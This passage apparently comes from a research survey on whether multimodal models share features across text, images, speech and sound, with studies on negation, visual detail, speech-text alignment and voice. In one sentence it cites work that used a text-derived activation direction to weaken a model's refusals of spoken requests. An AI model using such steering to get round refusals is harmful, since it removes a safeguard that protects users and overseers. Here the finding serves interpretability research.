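The argument assumes that languages can say nearly the same things, but their vocabularies differ a lot. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, call a sensation codable in a language if some expression in that language is true exactly when the sensation occurs. In English, "blue" is such an expression. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue, so a speaker might compare a blue thing to the shallow sea over sand. The comparison conveys blue but does not code it, because the listener has to guess how shallow the sea is and whether the speaker means its colour or texture.

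Some philosophers reply that people can say anything they can think, if necessary by adding words to the language. Levinson and Majid concede that this may be true in principle, but any language at a given time has a finite vocabulary. They also suggest that some content can't be expressed in any language. For example, nobody seems able to describe a face well enough for a stranger to pick it out at a station. A better vocabulary for faces must be hard to invent, since the police would presumably have one otherwise. Recognising a face depends on the precise spacing of many features, while words sort things into categories.

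Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, measured how languages differ. They asked 313 people, speakers of 20 languages including three sign languages, to name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. For each item, they computed how consistently people named it:

D = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of descriptions, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of times each different description occurred. If eight of ten people say "red" and two say "pink", D is (56 + 2)/90 ≈ 0.64. If all ten give different answers, D is 0.

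The senses ranked in 13 different orders across the 20 languages, though smell scored low in most of them. English speakers agreed well on colours and shapes and poorly on smells. In Umpila, an Australian language, smells had the highest score and shapes the lowest, and in Malay it was the other way round.

Some languages lack words that others have, so a model trained on English and Yélî Dnye might have a feature for "blue" that no single Yélî Dnye word activates. But these gaps are coarse compared with the detail in a photograph. Neither language has a word for the exact shade of a particular dog's coat. Text in either language leaves out almost all of the same fine detail, which is partly why translation loses so little.

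### A photograph written out as numbers

The opposite objection is that text can encode any image. A 448 × 448 colour photograph consists of 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 numbers. Writing out those numbers as text preserves everything in the photograph, including the shade of the coat.

A photograph typed out as a list of numbers contains the image's information, but a model also needs structure it can use. If the camera moves slightly, almost every number in the list changes while the scene stays the same. To find the dog, a language model would have to process more than half a million numbers as an image encoder does, and training on ordinary text does little to teach it how. Information is present if some procedure could recover it from the input, readable if a simple classifier can recover it from the model's activations, and used if changing it changes the model's answer. The information in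 the typed-out photograph is present, but probably neither readable nor used.

Web designers write colours as short hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, often near the colour's name, so a language model can learn what the codes mean.

### What models learn about the senses from text

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) used such codes in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli, all specified in text, and asked the models to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with people's judgements.

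The best model's correlation with people was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The consonant figure is high given that two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from GPT-4's colour ratings. When they asked GPT-4 to name colours in Russian, using the same hex codes as in English, it divided the blues into *siniy* (dark) and *goluboy* (light), roughly as Russian speakers do.

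GPT-4 was also trained on images. But its lead over the average of the older models was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste, so better training on text probably explains more of the improvement than training on images does.

Text can evidently teach a model how sensations relate to one another, at least for things people write about, but this is the weakest sense of "shared". The models never had to tell apart two sounds with the same description, and timbre, which is hard to put into words, had the lowest correlation.

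A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 properties, using nearly the same instructions as earlier surveys of people. Some properties, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is, weren't directly about the senses. Others were sensory or motor, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the hand or foot. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images.

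For each model and property, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory properties, but in only 4 of 24 for sensory properties and 2 of 20 for motor properties. Those six sensory and motor results all came from GPT-4.

They then tested whether images explained GPT-4's advantage. If so, GPT-4 should have improved most over GPT-3.5 on properties closely related to vision, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of a property's link to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

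This is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in much more than images, and their developers haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can apparently reach that level without pictures. A model could also learn from text how to rate how much people smell flowers, and still have nothing that corresponds to the smell.

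### Negation when a model matches pictures with text

Negation is the best-studied case of content that text can state but a picture can't. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced the standard tests. In the first, a model has to find pictures that include one thing but not another. In the second, it chooses between descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny.

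CLIP does badly when the right answer is a denial. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports its accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. It scored 69.1 per cent when the correct description was purely positive, 39.3 per cent when it combined a positive statement with a denial, and 6.8 per cent when it was only a denial. A score so far below chance means that CLIP systematically ranks the right answer too low. "There is no giraffe" contains the word "giraffe", which matches poorly with a picture that has no giraffe.

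Negation can be read from CLIP's text encoder, but CLIP makes little use of it when matching text with pictures. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish 4,000 captions from negated versions of them. At layer 4 of the text encoder, it was at least 99 per cent accurate on new captions. The classifier may only have detected words such as "not", and not what they applied to. But steering the text encoder along the direction the classifier had found raised the share of searches whose top picture showed the right scene without the excluded thing from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent.

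Pokhrel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by never asking CLIP to match a denial. For "no toaster", their method measures the evidence e for a toaster in the picture and reflects it around a reference level c:

score = 2c − e

In an invented example where c is 0.25, a picture with strong evidence of a toaster (0.30) scores 0.20, and one with weak evidence (0.18) scores 0.32. In a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of images, accuracy rose from 24.8 to 82.4 per cent, although the best results also depended on comparing the competing answers. A system can therefore check a denial against a photograph even if nothing in its image vectors represents the denial. The method works for missing objects but not for "a skier not looking at the camera", where the skier is in the picture.

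Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, translated the multiple-choice test into six languages. MultiCLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP, scored between 38.9 and 43.3 per cent in all seven languages, including English. Its difficulty with negation is nearly the same in each, which suggests that the problem comes from matching text with pictures, not from differences between languages.

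The equal scores don't prove that MultiCLIP represents negation in the same way in every language. A correction designed for English raised MultiCLIP's English score from 40.6 to 66.1 per cent but lowered its Russian score from 43.3 to 36.3. The correction splits each sentence into affirmed and denied parts, and may simply do this badly in Russian. Most of the translations were also unchecked machine output.

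### Negation when a model answers in words

Models that answer in text do better, but they also have trouble. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions such as "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" and offered two answers. The best of 20 models fell from 92.2 per cent on the original questions to 72.7 per cent on the negated ones. People scored 89 per cent on a sample of 100.

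Cai, Rostami and Thomason (October 2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, found scores of 70.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65.1 per cent for InternVL3-8B on the same test. When the prompt also included an outline of the question's form and one sentence of advice on answering such questions, the scores rose to 75.5 and 79.1 per cent. The advice contained no information about the picture, so the models had been misinterpreting some of the questions rather than failing to find the answer in the image. Both models are fairly small, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The tests also do not cover possibility or obligation.

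### Visual detail that never reaches the answer

An adapter model can also lose detail from a picture before it answers, and the connector is an obvious place to check. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares each picture's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. It also trains a network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, patch by patch. Patches that the network rebuilds badly may have lost detail. A change of neighbours is weaker evidence of loss, because a connector can move the pictures' vectors relative to each other without discarding any information.

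In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that language models neglect visual details that have no name. They marked a point on an object in one photograph and asked models which of four points in another photograph matched it. Some points had names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For comparison, they matched the points directly by the similarity of the model's internal vectors. They repeated the test with drawings of common shapes, such as stars, and of random squiggles. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

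| Material | Best answers in words | Match from internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Named points | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |

Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score on squiggles to 37.7 per cent, apparently because it invented descriptions and then relied on them. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved their scores a lot. Training them directly on the matching task improved scores even more, and the internal vectors showed less sign of words, so names are useful but not necessary.

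*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, November 2026) disputed the explanation. Matching by internal vectors relies on being told where each shape is, whereas the model has to work that out for itself. The correct squiggle is also an exact copy, so the comparison mostly detects identical pixels. Zhang instead trained a classifier on the model's activations at the position where it produces its answer. With a different prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B matched 41 per cent of squiggles correctly and the classifier matched 64 per cent. For shapes with names, both scores were higher but the difference was almost as large, so names didn't explain why the model answered worse than its activations allowed.

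Zhang also removed or amplified the signal that the classifier was reading, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model wasn't using that signal even though it contained the right answer. With photographs of different objects of the same kind, the information was in the image positions but never reached the answer position. Training only the few attention heads that compare the two pictures, about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. A wrong answer about a visual detail is therefore poor evidence that the detail is missing from the model.

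### Missing content or a different arrangement

When image and text representations disagree, either one of them lacks some content or both have it and arrange it differently. Adding detail to the text can help tell these apart. A researcher could make pictures of a dog that differ only in the shade of its coat, then describe each one with increasing precision, for example as "a grey dog", then as "a dark, slightly bluish grey dog", then with the hex code added. A control set should have equally long descriptions in which the extra words are about something other than the shade.

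At each length, the researcher measures the agreement between an image model and a language model and divides it by the same-modality ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.60, a rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.42 (invented figures) is a rise from 40 to 70 per cent of the ceiling. The researcher then uses simple classifiers to test whether the shade can be read from each model's activations.

| Shade readable from pictures | Shade readable from text | Agreement as descriptions get longer | Likeliest explanation |
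|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only from long descriptions | Rises close to the ceiling | Short descriptions left the shade out |
| Yes | Yes | Stays well below the ceiling | Both have the shade but arrange it differently |
| Yes | No | Hardly changes | The text lacks the shade, or the language model can't extract it |
| No | Yes | Hardly changes | The image model has lost the shade |

For the second row, the researcher can fit a map on some shades and test whether it predicts the positions of others. If it does, the two arrangements are related. For the third row, the researcher can ask people to pick the right shade from a colour chart using only the description. If they succeed, the text contains the information and the failure comes from the language model.

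Without the classifiers, a plateau like the one Koepke and colleagues found with longer captions could fit either the second row or the third.

When a sentence expresses something that one picture can't, the researcher has to use a series of pictures. One photograph can't convey that a dog must stay off the sofa, but a series in which its owner keeps sending it away comes close. If the series matches the sentence much better than any single picture does, the original mismatch came partly from using only one picture.

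### Features that respond to only one modality

Suppose an SAE feature for the mottled pattern in a dog's coat is active on photographs but never on captions. The feature might represent something text can't express, but it's also possible that the captions don't mention the pattern, or that the SAE learned a separate text feature for it, as it often does for ordinary concepts such as baseball. Some features, like the ones Dhimoïla and colleagues found for badly cropped pictures, are about the format, so we wouldn't expect them in other modalities.

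The researcher should therefore try long descriptions that spell out the pattern, and look for a text feature that is active on the captions of the same photographs. If neither method finds a counterpart, the feature is evidence against full coverage. It isn't evidence against a common direction for "dog", just as a feature for French quotation marks isn't evidence against shared meaning between French and English. A text-only feature for "must" is also expected. Separate image and text features for "asleep" would be stronger evidence against sharing, because a photograph and a caption can both convey it easily.

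## Use speech and other sounds as intermediate cases

A photograph differs from its caption in both format and content, while a recording of the caption read aloud differs mainly in format. The recording is continuous, like the photograph, but it contains the same words as the text in the same order. If a model shares features between speech and text as it does between two languages, continuous input alone doesn't prevent sharing. Instrumental music and environmental sounds are also continuous, but they contain no words.

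| Input | Format | Content compared with an English text | Usual pairing in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written English | Tokens from a fixed list | The same | – |
| Written French | Tokens from a fixed list | Nearly the same | Few or no translations |
| Speech | Continuous, or learned codes | The same words, plus a voice | Transcripts |
| Music and other sounds | Continuous, or learned codes | Only partly expressible in words | Captions |
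| Photographs | Continuous, or learned codes | Only partly expressible in words | Captions |

Pictures of printed text are the equivalent control for images.

### Transcripts and captions as training pairs

A transcript can be recovered from a recording more exactly than a caption can from a photograph, because a caption writer chooses what to mention and a transcriber has almost no choice. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the speech-recognition model Whisper to transcribe 200 spoken questions from each of two benchmarks. Its average word error rate was 3.3 per cent on one and 4.7 per cent on the other.

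It is also easy to match each word in a transcript to part of the recording, since both run in the same order, whereas the word order of a caption doesn't show where each object is in the picture. Speech and its transcript therefore meet two of the conditions that favour sharing between languages, because they have nearly the same content and the data show which parts correspond. Whether they also require the same continuation depends on the task. A written answer to a spoken question usually depends only on the words, but a model that has to continue the recording must also predict the voice.

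The transcript leaves out the voice completely, including the speaker's identity, tone and pace. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines how much this matters for a given task:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A recording can reveal more about the right answer to a task than its transcript does. The difference is close to zero for identifying the topic of a news story but may be large for detecting sarcasm. Training a model only to produce transcripts rewards it for keeping the words and does little to make it keep anything else.

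### Matching stretches of sound to words

Hsu and colleagues gave four speech models the same questions as text and as synthetic speech, and compared the activations. They first had to match two sequences of different lengths, such as 75 speech vectors and about ten tokens for the caption about the dog. They measured the similarity between every speech vector and every token, then looked for the best path through both sequences that never moves backwards. If this path matched vectors 20 to 28 with "dog", they averaged those nine vectors and paired the result with the token. This method doesn't work for photographs, because their patches don't follow the order of the words.

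For each question, Hsu and colleagues used CKA to compare every speech layer with every text layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, early speech layers did not resemble any text layer. Similarity rose in the middle of the network, where each speech layer resembled several text layers about equally. Similarity also rose there in a stricter test, which used a single speech vector per token and shuffled tokens as the baseline.

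The evidence for whole questions is weaker. When each question was represented by one vector and mismatched questions were the baseline, only one of four combinations of model and benchmark met all the study's criteria. The clearest similarity is therefore in how the words within one question relate to one another.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Modality Gap* that models learn to match sounds with words without being explicitly trained to align them. They joined Whisper's encoder to four language models and trained each combination in two ways, adjusting either all of the language model's weights or only a small added set. For each text token, they found the most similar speech vector. Its position in the recording closely followed the token's position in the text, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

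In deeper layers, speech and text vectors pointed in more similar directions but were farther apart. Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a divergence in magnitude. But distance can also grow when all vectors become longer. For example, two hypothetical vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 10 apart. If both grow to length 50 and their similarity rises to 0.8, they are about 32 apart, even though their lengths are still equal. In LLaMA-Omni, a related model, Hsu and colleagues found that vectors grew from a length of about 5 to over 40 between the eighth and the last layer. The growing distance is therefore weak evidence that models represent speech and text differently.

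### Similar representations, different answers

All four models that Hsu and colleagues tested answered spoken questions less accurately than typed ones. Speech researchers often call this difference in accuracy a modality gap too, but the geometry doesn't determine its size. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni. In the last column, the model answered from a Whisper transcript of the recording.

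| Questions | Typed | Spoken | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMMLU (school and university subjects) | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| VoiceBench BBH (reasoning) | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Chain-of-truth puzzles, part of BBH | 89.6% | 52.0% | – |

In the chain-of-truth puzzles, each person says whether the previous one lies, and the model has to decide whether the last one tells the truth. The answer is yes or no, so a score of 52 per cent is close to guessing. The low score may partly be due to the many names in the puzzles, which are hard to recognise. Whisper got 9.7 per cent of the words wrong here, compared with about 3 per cent in the other reasoning tasks. But on the reasoning questions as a whole, Qwen2.5-Omni did better with Whisper's imperfect transcripts than with the recordings. On SpeechMMLU, it did worse with the transcripts. Transcribing also changes the format of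 the prompt, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using audio instead of text.

To find where the two routes separate, Hsu and colleagues computed a margin at each layer:

margin = probability of the right answer − probability of the best wrong answer

Of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were typed and 107 correctly only when they were spoken. Over the last six layers, the typed margin was higher by an average of 0.14 for the first group, and the spoken margin was higher by 0.23 for the second. The typed and spoken routes were similar in the middle layers and diverged in the late ones. Sorting questions by the final answer guarantees some difference at the end, so this result shows where the routes diverge but doesn't explain why.

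Attention may contribute. In the last six layers, 90 per cent of a typical attention head's attention was spread over 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text. When Hsu and colleagues concentrated the attention on fewer positions of the recording, the model's output favoured one answer more strongly, though not necessarily the right one.

Many of the errors seem easy to reverse. When the recordings were played 1.2 times as fast, the model correctly answered 113 of the 233 questions it had previously gotten right only as text. But it also made enough new errors on other questions that total accuracy rose by just 2.2 percentage points, which could be chance. A model that lacked the relevant features for speech would be unlikely to correct so many of its errors after such a small change.

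Of the other two models, Qwen2-Audio had almost no similarity between speech and text in its middle layers and an accuracy gap of 43 points on SpeechMMLU. Its gap on the reasoning questions was only 2 points, mainly because it was close to guessing with both speech and text. In LLaMA-Omni, speech and text were similar across most layers, yet it had the largest gap on SpeechMMLU, about 59 points, partly because some of its answers to spoken questions did not follow the required format.

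Xiang and colleagues found a closer link between similarity and accuracy. Their alignment path score is the similarity between each text token and its best-matching speech vector, averaged over all tokens and layers. Among models trained with the small added set of weights, this score accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap, compared with 75 per cent for the similarity of whole sequences. Both relationships were much weaker when training adjusted all the weights. The data points were also snapshots of a few models at different stages of training. Similarity and accuracy on speech both tend to improve during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

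They therefore tested the connection by intervening. In each question, they took the three tokens whose speech vectors matched the text worst and turned those speech vectors to point in the same direction as the text vectors.

| Model and training | Spoken | Spoken, three vectors turned | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 33.5% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, added weights | 38.9% | 40.5% | 47.9% |
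| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 36.5% | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, added weights | 45.8% | 49.2% | 53.2% |

Accuracy rose in three of the four models, so later layers can evidently use a text direction in the middle of a recording. However, the text vectors came from the correct typed question, so the edit may only have supplied a word the model had misrecognized. In one example, a model had taken "Brittany" for "Britain". Giving speech vectors the same length as the text vectors usually lowered accuracy, another sign that direction matters more than length.

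The strongest causal evidence for shared features comes from Foo and Lee, who used a direction found in text to weaken refusals of spoken requests. Together with the middle-layer match, this shows that continuous input doesn't prevent sharing. The accuracy gap doesn't contradict this, since models also sometimes get a fact right in one language and wrong in another. But the gap does mean that a match in the middle layers doesn't guarantee that a model uses what it has represented equally well across types of input.

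### Speech encoders and speech tokens

Most of these models receive speech from an encoder, often one trained to transcribe. The encoder may already do much of the conversion from sound to words, much as CLIP links pictures to captions. Billa tested how closely such models behave like a pipeline that transcribes speech and then answers. To make the comparison fair, he built each pipeline from Whisper and the same language model that the speech model contained.

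Ultravox, built on Llama 3.1 8B, answered almost exactly like its pipeline when classifying news stories. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 out of 1, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. The logit lens revealed words of the transcript inside the model, and erasing text-related directions showed that the model needed them. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own pipeline, scoring 0.54 when judging whether film reviews were positive, so a model with an encoder doesn't necessarily work like a transcriber.

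Other developers replace the encoder's continuous output with speech tokens, discrete codes that the main network has to learn much as it learns a new language. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models trained on sentences that switch between text and speech tokens. A sentence might begin with the text "the dog is asleep", continue with speech tokens for "on a red", and end with the text "sofa". The models were trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech.

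In a speech model based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens showed mainly speech tokens in the first two or three layers, mainly text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech tokens again at the end. In 62 per cent of cases, the word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens for at least one layer and position within the word. This is a generous measure, but other words of similar frequency scored much lower. For a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the middle layers also produced "London", which was not in the recording. This resembles Llama 2's use of English words while it translates into Chinese.

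Sternberg and colleagues then varied the starting point and the training data.

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken word readable |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and mixed sentences | 49% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 4% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and mixed sentences | 2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 6% |

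The spoken word became readable only when the model had already been trained on text and the data mixed speech with text. More mixing didn't always help. The figure fell to 3 per cent when mixed sentences made up five-sixths of the data.

Speech tokens seem to depend more on explicit links to text than written languages depend on links to each other. Leino and Tiedemann's models shared features between English and Finnish even without translated sentence pairs. Building sentences that mix speech and text also requires a transcript with a time stamp for every word. But the measures differ, and the models trained without mixed sentences may have shared features that the logit lens can't detect, as BLOOM did.

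### What happens to the voice

Speech can also be the better input. On MMSU, a benchmark whose questions can depend on stress, intonation, emotion or background sound, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with speech than with text, and MiniCPM-o 27 points higher. Tone and background sound explain only part of this, because both models also gained at least 29 points on translation and over 50 on words with several meanings, where one would expect the words to matter most. The scoring software couldn't interpret 257 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 2,420 answers to text, compared with only one of its answers to speech, but formatting made almost no difference for MiniCPM-o.

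Other tests suggest that models often make little use of the speaker's voice. Billa had them identify emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Qwen2.5-7B, given only Whisper's transcripts, was right 51.8 per cent of the time. The three open speech models had the recordings but scored between 30.2 and 43.6 per cent.

The information may have been missing, or the models may have failed to use it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, separated these possibilities with recordings of the same or nearly the same words spoken in different ways, for example as a question or a statement, or angrily or neutrally. They tested four models on up to three collections, which made 11 usable combinations, and computed

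recovery = (score from audio − score from transcript) ÷ (score from transcript with the tone written out − score from transcript)

A recovery of 100 per cent means that hearing the tone helps as much as reading a description of it. In eight of the 11 combinations, the right category could be read from a late layer, but in seven of those eight the model used it only partly or not at all in its answers. Three models recovered about a third of the possible improvement in telling questions from statements. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, called every recording a statement, although a simple classifier could separate questions from statements perfectly using its activations. In Phi-4-multimodal, by contrast, the speech encoder had already lost much of the information about emotion.

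Peng and Nuchged also added the average difference between two sets of recordings, such as angry and neutral ones, to the models' activations. This always moved the answer in the intended direction. Strong edits made the models recognise nearly all the angry recordings but also label some neutral ones as angry, so the edits biased the models towards answering "angry" more than they restored correct judgement. Editing 33 to 102 SAE features had much the same effect. Some of the emotion features varied with the loudness of the voice.

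These results come close to showing shared features for tone, because the researchers identified the category from the model's scores for words such as "question" and "statement". But the prompt asked about the tone, which may have made those words easier to detect. A stronger test would take the direction for anger from the model's activations on sentences such as "she shouted furiously" and add it to the activations for a neutral recording.

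An SAE can help show which features relate to the words and which to the voice. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CosyVoice3, which reads text aloud by predicting speech tokens. They classified each feature by whether its 20 strongest activations fell on text, speech or a mixture. The share of mixed features peaked at 47 per cent in layer 12 and fell to 4 per cent by layer 20, where most features responded to speech.

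The 47 per cent figure probably overstates the sharing. Before any layer had processed the tokens, 43 per cent of features were already mixed, and these can hardly represent a common meaning. When Koriagin and colleagues had Gemini describe the mixed features of layer 20 and then match the descriptions to new examples, it did only slightly better than chance. Some individual cases were convincing, such as a feature for the sound "ohl" in both spelling and speech.

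Steering with one voice feature raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Another changed the speaker's apparent gender, and a third made the speech faster or slower while preserving the words. At least some properties of the voice therefore have their own directions.

The separation is less clear in audio-only models. *AudioSAE* (2026) tried to stop a model from recognising the sound of the letter A. This required removing 1,152 features, about 19 per cent of the total, whereas removing a concept such as gender from a text model can take only tens. The model still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent of the features were removed, so the features were partly separate. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE to put words in one group of features and speaker, emotion and prosody (the rhythm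 and melody of speech) in another. This may be useful for editing recordings, but training imposes the division, so the result can't show that the original model separated them.

### Speech in several languages

When a French speaker reads the translated caption aloud, both the language and the format change. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared Whisper's vectors for sentences in several languages and found speech features shared across them, mainly in the later layers of the encoder. Those layers are in the middle of the whole model, because a second network then turns their output into text. The pattern therefore resembles the one in language models.

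This supports sharing between spoken languages, but not yet the claim that speech behaves like a second language. To test that claim, a researcher could give one model a set of typed English questions, their typed French translations and English recordings of them, then compare the model's activations at each layer after subtracting each set's average. If the recordings matched the typed English at least as well as the French translations did, changing from text to speech would be no greater an obstacle to sharing than changing languages. Adding French recordings would show whether the effect of making both changes equals the sum of their separate effects.

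### Music and environmental sound

A recording without words is much more like a photograph, since five people might describe the same clip as traffic, birdsong, a busy morning, a passing lorry or a noisy street. The standard tools are audio-caption models, which learn from sounds and captions as CLIP learns from pictures and captions. Like CLIP, they have a modality gap.

*COMET* divides the vectors of such a model into an average for each modality, a part that sounds and captions have in common, and a remainder. To find the common part, it looks for a direction u for captions and a direction v for sounds that make this sum as large as possible:

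(t₁·u)(a₁·v) + (t₂·u)(a₂·v) + …

Here tᵢ and aᵢ are the vectors of a caption and its sound, with the averages subtracted. The sum is large if captions that score high along u describe sounds that score high along v. The method then finds further pairs of directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones.

Only about 100 of the 1,024 pairs mattered, and the two directions in each of those pairs also pointed in similar ways. The right sound was among the top ten for 52.2 per cent of captions with all 1,024 dimensions and 54.1 per cent with only the 100 strongest pairs, so the rest contributed nothing to the match.

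A second test shows that the common part can serve the same function for text and sound. The researchers trained a network to write captions from text vectors alone, then gave it sounds. It scored 20.7 on a standard caption measure when they corrected only the average, and 27.5 when they used the 100 matched directions. A network trained on sounds from the start scored 26.8. However, the researchers found the matched directions using true pairs of sounds and captions, and writing captions requires only the information that captions contain. The directions are also broader than most features. Captions that scored high on the first direction described traffic together with birds, which often occur in the same recordings, while later directions seemed to represent machinery, coins and sirens.

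Music gives a similar result. In *SLAP*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 260,000 captioned tracks. Each encoder learned to predict the other's vector for the same track, as well as a slowly updated copy of its own, and mismatched pairs were not pushed apart. This almost eliminated the modality gap on two of three collections. Yet the right caption ranked first for only 5.7 per cent of the tracks in one of those collections, compared with 5.3 per cent for an ordinary contrastive model. Guinot and colleagues point out that a piece of music often has no single correct caption, which removing the gap can't change.

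Sounds without words therefore share structure with text, as Wu and colleagues' animal recordings also suggested. The match seems to be broad rather than detailed, since Koepke and colleagues found that text and audio models agreed less about the closest neighbours as their collections grew. The speech studies used different models, so part of the contrast may come from how developers built them. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could use one model that accepts both speech and other sounds, play it a dog barking and a person saying "a dog is barking", and compare each recording with the same typed sentence. Both recordings are continuous and go through the same network, so if the spoken sentence matched much better, the difference would come from the words.
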